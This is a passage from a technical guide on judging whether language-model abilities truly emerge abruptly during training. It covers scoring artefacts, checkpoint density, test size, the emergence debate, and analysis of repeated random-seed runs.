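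On the naming task, the first pass can also be misleading because it comes too early. Accuracy on a two-choice test starts near 50%, so an untrained model may pass that threshold by luck before the real decline and recovery. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by dating the recovery from the first checkpoint after the low point with accuracy above 50%. They traced part of the decline to heads that copied the repeated name before the model had learned to suppress it, so learning to copy can temporarily make another score worse.

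Some researchers date stages without a task score, for example from the shape of the loss around the current weights, as in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). For a task score, the practical approach is to test every checkpoint through to the end of the run and report the first sustained pass, the peak, the last pass and the final score. If the criterion is three passes in a row, the report should also give its length in tokens, which depends on the checkpoint spacing. An ability has to last at least 10 million tokens to count if checkpoints are 5 million tokens apart, but at least 40 billion if they are 20 billion apart.

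## Checking whether the score made the jump

A model's accuracy may rise from near zero to near perfect within a few checkpoints while the probabilities it gives to the right tokens rise steadily. The onset can then be dated precisely even though the model did not change abruptly. Most of the debate about such jumps concerns models thousands of times larger than those discussed here, but the same arithmetic applies at any size.

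### The claim and the objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

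This is a jump across model sizes. Each point on the curve is a separate, finished model, so the curve can't show whether any one network changed abruptly during training. Every model might have improved smoothly, with the larger ones getting further. Conversely, every run might contain an abrupt change, but at different times, so that the final scores rise smoothly with size. Only a jump during a single run, where researchers test the same network at successive checkpoints, could reflect a phase change.

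Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score the answers can produce the jump across sizes. Their argument has five premises:

1. As the number of parameters N grows, the loss per token falls smoothly, for example as L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.
2. The probability of the right token is e^−L, so it rises smoothly too.
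3. Many tests give no credit for a partly right answer. If all k tokens have to be right, the chance of success is about e^−kL, which stays near zero for much longer. If the right option only has to be the top choice, the score on an item switches from 0 to 1 at a single point.
4. A small test can't distinguish a low accuracy from zero.
5. Few large models exist, so the steep part of the curve often falls between two of them.

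The first premise is the least secure. The argument depends on smooth improvement on the tokens of one task, but scaling laws describe the average loss over ordinary text. Chang and colleagues found that, within training runs, a smooth average can hide sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens. The third premise is that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

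"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score created the jump, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. The same outputs showed gradual-looking improvement when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. The paper also deliberately produced a jump in networks that reconstruct images. Their error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

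In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scores: exact match, and whether the model's top choice among several options is correct. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use these scores. The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues show convincingly that the choice of score can produce a jump, but not that every jump arises this way, which they explicitly say they don't claim.

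### Two smooth improvements that look abrupt

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and each token is right with the same probability p, which rises by 0.1 from one checkpoint to the next.

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, but exact match gains 5, 9, 16 and then 26 percentage points. The exact-match curve steepens but doesn't jump, though it would look more like a jump with longer answers or missing checkpoints. With 20 tokens, exact match would be about one in a million at the first checkpoint, 1% at the fourth and 12% at the fifth. With five tokens and only the first and last checkpoints, it would go from 3% to 59% in one step.

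Multiplying the token probabilities is exact for a single prompt if each is measured with the earlier correct tokens in place, but it is only approximate for an average over many prompts. If a model gets half of the answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, its per-token accuracy and exact match are both 50%, but p⁵ is about 3%. Comparing measured exact match with p⁵ is still a quick way to see whether answer length could explain a steep rise.

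The other way to create a jump needs only one token. In this example, the probability of the right token rises steadily while the probability of the most likely wrong token falls.

| Checkpoint | Right token | Rival | ln (right / rival) | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | rival |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.78 | rival |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.31 | rival |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | right token |
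| 5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.53 | right token |

Accuracy on this item is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, although nothing unusual happened between the third and fourth checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses a similar rule to date when a model starts repeating a number sequence. For each prompt, the date is the point when the next number becomes the model's top choice. These dates are useful for comparing runs, but the rule produces a step even when the probabilities change gradually.

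If the items on a test cross over at different times, the total score can rise gradually even though each item's score changes in a single step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score as A = P(Z > τ), the share of cases in which a continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. Here Z is the log ratio in the table and τ is zero. Suppose the average of Z rises from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and the values for individual items are normally distributed around that average.

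| Average of Z | Accuracy if items are alike (standard deviation 0.25) | Accuracy if items vary (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 69% |

The same steady improvement looks abrupt on the first test and gradual on the second. Blocks of random tokens are all about equally hard to copy, so top-choice accuracy on a copying test is particularly likely to jump even when the model is improving steadily.

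### When the smooth score measures something else

Finding a smooth score doesn't prove that the choice of score created the jump, because the smooth score may be improving for a different reason. A year before the objection appeared, Wei and colleagues rescored six BIG-Bench tasks by loss. On all six, the loss improved among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the models at first gave higher probabilities to both the right and wrong options. Those probabilities diverged only at a larger model size, where accuracy also began to rise.

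Something similar could easily happen with "3 + 4 =". Suppose a small model learns that a digit comes next, and the probability of each of the ten digits goes from 0.1% to 10%. The log probability of "7" improves by 4.6 nats, yet the model has learned nothing about addition. If it then learned to add abruptly, the long smooth improvement beforehand would make the change look less sudden than it was. A better score is the margin between the right answer and plausible wrong ones:

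m = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer).

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses this margin to compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For most of the grammatical rules it covers, the margin grew during the same part of training as accuracy, while the training loss fell smoothly. Those transitions were therefore not just a result of measuring accuracy, although the margin may still have grown gradually.

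Edit distance has a different weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is only one token off, but it is wrong by 7,000. This kind of partial credit measures how much an answer looks like the right one, which may be of no use to someone who needs the total.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes the broader argument using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases smoothly with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require every step to be right, and researchers often can't break such a task into steps before somebody has solved it. The post concludes that even when the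 loss is predictable, it may be unclear which tasks the next model will solve. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2024), similarly objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

This seems right as an argument about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the network reorganised. The athlete's muscles didn't change suddenly at one metre. Exact match is the right score for judging when a model becomes useful, but looking for a phase change also requires the smooth score. Smooth scores are also better for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 training corpora in which scores based on likelihood made five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute.

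### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues gave the most direct experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), where they plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They followed three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 to 3 trillion training tokens, and trained another 28 with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size, so one curve described both how scores changed during training and how they differed between models.

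On eight of Du and colleagues' 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to rise. Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until about the same loss, so the bend was not caused by using accuracy as the score.

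The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average if A is right a quarter of the time. A model that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting any better at picking the right answer. Continuous scores thus need a chance level, just as accuracy does, and Du and colleagues count only Brier scores below 0.75 as progress. By that standard, the Brier score improved at the same threshold as the other measures.

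These results are good evidence that discontinuous scores don't create every such pattern. But the pattern that remained was a bend followed by gradual improvement, not a jump. Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, where a single wrong step can make the answer wrong. Their checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart, more than 70 times the largest training budget considered here. The value of 2.2 depends on their text and tokeniser, as they point out, so it isn't a target for a small model.

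Later tests of the idea of a loss threshold have had mixed results. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, but very different abilities after a change in the data, so loss is not always enough to predict an ability. They also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and the threshold also appeared in the validation loss. If sums behave the same way, a model that learns nothing from a mixture with 0.1% sums might still learn from one with 1%.

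Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This weakens the case for a universal threshold in model size. However, the models differed in architecture and training data, and pooling them could easily smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a 2.42-million-parameter transformer, much closer in size to the models discussed here. The model was trained on sequences of five-number lists, with each sequence following a fixed rule. Each input switched back and forth between several sequences, and a label showed which one came next. When a sequence resumed, the model had to continue it from where it had stopped. The score was mean squared error, which has no right-or-wrong cut-off that could create a jump.

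The first prediction after a label depends on recalling which sequence the label refers to. For the second prediction, the model can also use the vector that follows the label. The second prediction became accurate much earlier in training than the first. Daniels and colleagues traced the two predictions to separate circuits, and found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of translations by OLMo models. An average over all the tokens in an answer can therefore make two separate onsets look like one gradual rise.

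*Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall*, a workshop abstract on the same task, explores the idea that emergence depends largely on the training loss. Loss falls over time within a single run, so a loss threshold is hard to tell apart from a time threshold. Runs with different batch sizes would separate them. For copying, a researcher could check whether the onset comes at the same loss in each run but after very different numbers of tokens.

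*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and in losses on single examples. This is a fair reading of the evidence, so each jump needs its own check.

### The checks, in order

Rescoring the answers is the easiest check because it needs no new training. For every test item, the researcher should save the probability and rank of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. Saving the correct answer's margin over a few plausible wrong answers also helps. If exact match jumps while the margin and per-token accuracy (the share of correct tokens ranked first) rise steadily, the scoring method probably created the jump. If all three rise steeply within the same interval, something other than the scoring method must explain it.

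The next check is to plot the same results with both linear and logarithmic horizontal axes. Suppose accuracy rises in exact proportion to training, from 1% at 3 million tokens to 10% at 30 million and 100% at 300 million. These points form a straight line on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis spaces them equally, so the curve seems to stay flat and then shoot up. Plots against model size nearly always use a logarithmic axis.

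A logarithmic accuracy axis shows small improvements near zero but makes the rise from 10% to 100% look no larger than the rise from 1% to 10%. Berti and colleagues criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for this, because an increase to nearly 100% is large even if it looks smooth. In the five-token example, the logarithm of exact match rises fastest at the beginning, where exact match itself rises slowest. Researchers should report the number of training tokens over which the score rose, because that number doesn't depend on the axis.

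Adding checkpoints within a steep section shows whether the score climbs gradually there or jumps. In the same example, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints is 26 points. Adding a checkpoint where each token is right with probability 0.85 gives an exact match of 44% there and splits that gain in two. The largest gain is then 16 points, in the interval before the one that was split. Adding another checkpoint at 0.75 reduces the largest gain to 15 points. If the largest gain keeps shrinking as checkpoints are added, the rise is continuous, though it may still be fast. If almost all of the gain stays within one interval, however short, the change is abrupt at that resolution.

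Adding test items comes last in this order but often takes as little work as the other steps. For n independent items and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Test items | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Highest accuracy still plausible after no right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |

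The last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. On a 20-item test, the model with 8% accuracy in the five-token example would get every item wrong about one time in five, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a real accuracy of 8%. If two checkpoints near 50% are each tested on 20 different items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 16 points, so a gain of 25 points might be mostly luck. Using the same items at every checkpoint normally reduces this noise. In a copying test, the 49 predictions in one block share a context and aren't fully independent, so the number of blocks is a safer guide to precision than the number of predictions.

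*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples. None of these checks can show whether a single run was unusual, so the run also has to be repeated with more seeds.

### Why copying and sums can get different verdicts

The standard copying test scores one token at a time, so a jump in accuracy can't come from multiplying probabilities, but it could come from a switch in which token the model ranks first. However, Aoyama and colleagues saw the attention score, the head's contribution to the output and the mean rank change at about the same time as accuracy, and none of those three depends on which token ranks first. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found in the average loss is further evidence that right-or-wrong scoring didn't create the jump, because the loss doesn't use such scoring.

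Mean rank should still go on a logarithmic axis. A model can lower its mean rank from about 25,000 to 25 just by learning that tokens recur, and on a linear axis this early fall would hide the later fall from 25 to 1 that shows copying.

Even a continuous measure can turn a steady change into a steep curve. An attention head converts its match scores into weights with an exponential function. Suppose it reads from 100 positions, and the correct position's score exceeds the others, which are all equal, by s. The weight on the correct position is then e^s / (e^s + 99).

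| Advantage in match score, s | Weight on the right position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |

A steady rise in s therefore produces an S-shaped rise in attention. Probabilities behave the same way because the model computes them from logits with the same function. The rescoring check rules out the two obvious artefacts in the copying test, but it doesn't prove that the heads reorganised suddenly. Aoyama and colleagues' checkpoints were also 10 million tokens apart at this stage, so a rise lasting several million tokens would look immediate.

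Lv and colleagues scored their six-token copying test by exact match, so part of the steep rise in scores comes from the scoring method, even if the underlying ability also changed quickly.

Exact match on multi-digit sums has the same problem. Berti and colleagues quote three-digit addition scores of 1% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If three digits had to be right independently, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of these scores:

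| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

For each doubling of model size, exact match rises by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two, while the implied accuracy per digit rises by about 19 and then 13 points. The sudden acceleration in exact match therefore corresponds to a slight slowdown in accuracy per digit. The per-digit figures are only illustrative, because GPT-3's tokeniser often puts several digits into one token, some totals have four digits, and errors on different digits aren't independent. Still, they show that three exact-match scores can't establish a jump in the ability to add.

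Rescoring by digit can also reveal a real change. Suppose that, when adding two random three-digit numbers, a model sums each column correctly but never carries. Among the last three digits of the answer, the units are always right, the tens are right 55% of the time and the hundreds 50.5% of the time. All three are right in 30% of sums. If the model then learned to carry within a few updates, accuracy on the tens and hundreds would rise steeply while the units stayed at 100%. Scoring each place separately would show the full rise, while averaging over all three would make it look smaller.

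A researcher could apply the same checks to one training run and find that the jump in copying remains while the jump in addition mostly disappears. Copying random tokens requires one skill, all the items are about equally hard, and the standard test scores each token separately. Addition requires several skills, its difficulty varies with the number of carries, and tests usually give credit only when the whole answer is correct. The steep curve from Lee and colleagues compares separately trained models, so even after rescoring it can't show an abrupt change during training.

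### A reported phase transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a jump that does not appear in the training or validation loss. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level transformer on Tiny Shakespeare, a file of about 1.1 million characters, using five seeds. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters, always choosing the most likely next character. Hong and Hong split the output into words and counted a word as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training file.

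Several statistics changed together between steps 230 and 250 of a 600-step run. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and "you" replaced the fragments "y" and "yo". (The paper also calls these steps epochs, which would mean complete passes through the file. They are more likely to be updates, since a model that had read the file 200 times should be writing longer words.)

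The main evidence is a measure of how evenly the correct words were spread through the output. Hong and Hong cut the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, a standard model of independent random events. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to well below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret this reversal as a change from random to orderly use of words.

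But the reversal follows from the fixed size of the windows. The correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21, so a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, is the wrong baseline. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words follows a binomial distribution with mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones.

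| Share of words that are correct, q | Ratio for correct words | Ratio for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two ratios change places as the model gets more words right, even if the words are in random order. Hong and Hong offer a second statistic as independent confirmation, the divergence of the counts from a Poisson distribution. If the order is random, this divergence also depends only on q, rising for correct words and falling for incorrect ones, so its agreement with the ratios adds little.

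The reversal is therefore consistent with either a reorganisation or an ordinary increase in correct words. The model might still have improved abruptly, and the binomial calculation doesn't account for the peak in incorrect words or the brief return of the correct-word ratio towards 1. Hong and Hong compare this temporary worsening to a physical system crossing an energy barrier.

A simpler possible explanation is the way they generated the text. A small model that always picks the most likely character tends to repeat itself, and a slight change in probabilities can switch it from one repeated passage to another. The 30,000 characters may therefore provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent samples would. Writing "you" also combines both artefacts described earlier, because "o" must become the top choice after "y", and "u" after "yo", before the model can produce the whole word.

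If the scoring had produced the jump, we would expect a smooth loss, but an average over all characters could also hide a real change in a few of them. Hong and Hong did not examine the network's internals. They also left for future work the comparison of model sizes, which physicists use to identify a true phase transition. Their evidence supports a fairly quick change in the model's most likely output, but not a phase change. A more direct test would track the probabilities of "o" after "y" and "u" after "yo" through steps 200 to 300, and compare word counts from randomly sampled text with a binomial baseline.

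## Repeating the run with different seeds

A jump that remains after rescoring, closer checkpoints and a larger test could still be specific to one run. With another seed, it might come 50 million tokens later or never. Researchers therefore need several runs and need to look at each one separately, because an average can hide real jumps.

### Ten abrupt runs with a smooth average

Suppose ten runs differ only in their seeds, and each goes from 0 to 100% on a copying test between two neighbouring checkpoints. The first run reaches 100% at 110 million tokens, the second at 120 million, and so on up to 200 million. The average score rises by ten points every 10 million tokens and is 50% at 150 million, although no individual run scores 50% at any checkpoint.

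Ten models that improved steadily together would have the same average over this period as ten that improved abruptly at different times. But at 150 million tokens, the standard deviation across runs would be zero for the steady models and 50 points for the abrupt ones.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners whose accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% at different times, and the average was a smooth curve. When they aligned the curves at each learner's onset before averaging, the jump reappeared. They also aligned data from people learning to sort images into two categories, and average accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

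Lining up the curves can also create a false jump. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50%, but its score varies by luck because the test has only 20 items. If the onset is defined as the first score of 60% or more, every earlier score is below 60%, so the aligned curve rises at the onset even though the model hasn't changed. Smith and Ell found by simulation that this effect was negligible for leaps as large as those in their data. With a language model, a researcher can largely avoid this false jump by using half of the test items to find the onset and plotting accuracy on the other half.

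### One run at each model size

The opposite mistake is to see a threshold where the odds of success change only gradually. Suppose the smallest of five models has a 10% chance of learning to add in a given run, and the larger ones have chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. With new seeds, the switch could easily come at a different size.

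Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that sudden breakthroughs across model sizes can arise in this way. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting from one number to another. The addition models had roughly 0.3 to 42 million parameters, assuming their layers had the usual proportions. They wrote their answers backwards, with extra markers to help them match up the digits. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on longer ones, of 40 digits.

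At many sizes, the final scores formed two clusters, one for failed runs and one for largely successful runs. The most common score jumped at a particular size. The average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average among those runs mostly rose gradually, with the main exception at the step from two layers to three. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in the other, before the sizes at which the most common score jumped. Zhao and colleagues interpret the sizes where these runs first appeared as the minimum capacity for the task.

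On the counting task, average scores first fell and then rose as models got wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before it recovered. Zhao and colleagues also found one seed number whose scores jumped as the models grew and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Keeping the seed number fixed doesn't make the comparison fairer, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

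Exact match could have exaggerated the gap between the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. This continuous score still showed two clusters.

Training large language models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They trained the smaller model with 80 seeds per mixture.

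| Share of exam questions in the text | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | about 25% or more in every run |

With 10% exam questions, the larger model consistently scored around 25% or more. Guessing among four options also gives 25%, so the two clusters mainly separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't. The loss on the exam questions also formed two clusters at 10%, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had only one peak. But these runs shared nearly all their starting weights, so they are weak evidence about how much full training runs vary.

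A third experiment had models turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the question begins with "Does". A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead begins with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. With one mixture of training sentences and 80 seeds per size, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have concluded that larger models are much worse at grammar.

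### What this means for the dispute over emergence

These results support advocates of emergence on two points. Some models have an ability that otherwise similar models lack, even when it is measured with a continuous score, and some tasks require a minimum model size. But the size at which a single run succeeds may be well above that minimum, and a smaller model might succeed with another seed.

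Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of score can create a jump, and they were right to look for a smooth change underneath. Here the chance of success changes smoothly. But a continuous score doesn't always remove the jump, and even with a perfect forecast of that chance, we couldn't tell whether the next run would succeed.

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether the change during training is abrupt. Stopping every run at the same point can also produce two clusters, one of runs that succeed and one of runs that fail. If onsets are spread evenly between 200 and 400 million tokens and training ends at 300 million, half the runs will fail. This is a less likely explanation for the results of Zhao and colleagues, who trained their small arithmetic models until the models had mastered the training lengths. It is an obvious possibility when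 the training budget is tight, and training a few of the failed runs for longer would test it.

Copying from ordinary text seems to depend less on the seed. Aoyama and colleagues found similar onsets across three seeds in each of six set-ups. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some Pythia runs below 160 million parameters never learned to continue a repeated list of numbers.

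### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of repeated runs in this size range. It adds 45 new models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the five original Pythia models, this gives ten runs per size.

Accuracy on standard benchmarks varied little between seeds, and the main stages of learning came at similar times. Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. They suggest that it peaked early because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

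Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the next-token probabilities of five seeds per size. Models of the same size became more alike until about update 256, while they were learning word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about update 2,000, as they began to use context. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

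At Pythia's batch size, a run of 300 million tokens ends at update 143, before this divergence begins. Close agreement between seeds at that point would therefore be weak evidence that they will have similar onsets later. With smaller batches, copying begins within 300 million tokens, and the divergence probably does too.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, clearly went wrong. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by looking for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size and task.

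This rule works for a rare breakdown but not for an ability that several runs fail to learn. If three of ten runs score 0% and seven score 100%, the average is 70% and the standard deviation is 46 points. The failed runs are only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the rule flags none of them.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early warnings in the weights. They used a statistical model to sort checkpoints into five states, based on measures such as the size and spread of the weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs left the usual path well before their accuracy fell. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict final performance reliably, so it would save little training.

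### Separating starting weights from data order

The PolyPythias collection includes extra 160-million-parameter runs meant to change only the starting weights or only the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the weights in the three "weight-seed" runs differ from the original model's at update 0 but match them exactly at update 1, apparently because of a reset. These runs therefore have the same effective starting weights and data order as the original.

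This undermines at least one later comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the extra runs and suggested that data order might matter somewhat more than starting weights, but the runs can't support that conclusion if the starting weights hardly varied.

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports the reverse problem. Its seed setting changed the starting weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs used the same data order. Comparing the weights at updates 0 and 1, and the tokens in the first few batches, between runs would catch both mistakes.

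Even runs with the same seed can differ. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seed and code version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the rounding in the calculations. They tested how easily a preference passes from one model to another, and by that measure the retrained model was about as close to the original as a model trained on the same text in a different order.

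To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, researchers usually train every combination of several of each. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did this for fine-tuning and found that both contributed about equally to the variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that both also contributed about equally on unfamiliar kinds of test items, but that neither affected accuracy on familiar ones.

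The combination of starting weights and data order can matter more than either one alone. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities. The final losses were within 5% of one another, but after fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. They then paired each of ten sets of starting weights with each of ten data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights would do with other orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its order would do with other weights (0.02). Each pairing was run only once, so hardware differences could also have weakened these correlations.

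The full grid is necessary because the effect of the weights can depend on the order. Suppose weights A succeed with order 1 but fail with order 2, and weights B do the opposite. Each set of weights succeeds half the time, and so does each order, but the combination determines every result. A researcher who tested only order 1 would wrongly conclude that weights A are better.

### A procedure for repeated runs

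The number of seeds needed depends on how rare an outcome the researcher wants to detect. The middle column below gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

| Runs | Highest failure rate still plausible if all succeed | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |

Three seeds are enough for a rough check on when the onset occurs, but ten are a better minimum for judging how reliably a model learns something. If some runs succeed and others fail, 20 or more give a more useful estimate of the success rate. Showing that the scores form two clusters takes even more seeds, and Zhao and colleagues mostly used 80 to 250. Rare outcomes are easy to miss even with ten seeds. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models scored 30% or more after fine-tuning, so a random sample of ten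 would include none of them about 57% of the time.

The first ten runs should vary the starting weights and the data order together to measure their combined effect. If the results differ substantially, 16 more runs, pairing each of four sets of starting weights with each of four data orders, can separate the two effects. Repeating a few of these pairings with identical seeds shows how much of the remaining variation comes from the hardware and software.

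The main plot should show every run as its own thin line, and it can also include the average. A histogram of final scores shows whether they form clusters. Plotting the share of runs that have passed the test by each token count shows how widely the onsets vary. Every run should continue to the planned end because some abilities disappear after the model learns them.

Runs that never acquire the ability belong in the results. Suppose seven of ten runs have onsets at 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 170 and 200 million tokens, and three have not passed by 300 million. Leaving out the three gives an average onset of 146 million, which makes learning look faster and more reliable than it was. Counting them as 300 million raises the average to 192 million, but that figure depends on when training stopped. The median over all ten runs is 160 million, and longer training would not change it, because any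 onsets in the other three runs would come after 300 million.

A fair report would therefore be "seven of ten runs passed by 300 million tokens, with a median onset of 160 million". The 95% interval for the success rate is still wide, about 35% to 93%. If a run fails after a loss spike, the report should note this and give the results both with and without that run.

If every run fails, the training settings may be the cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings, such as learning rates, at several model sizes. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Using one learning rate for every size could therefore make the smallest models fail and create a false size threshold, however many seeds the researcher runs. Tuning each size separately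 before repeating the runs reduces this risk.

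## Looking inside the network for an abrupt change

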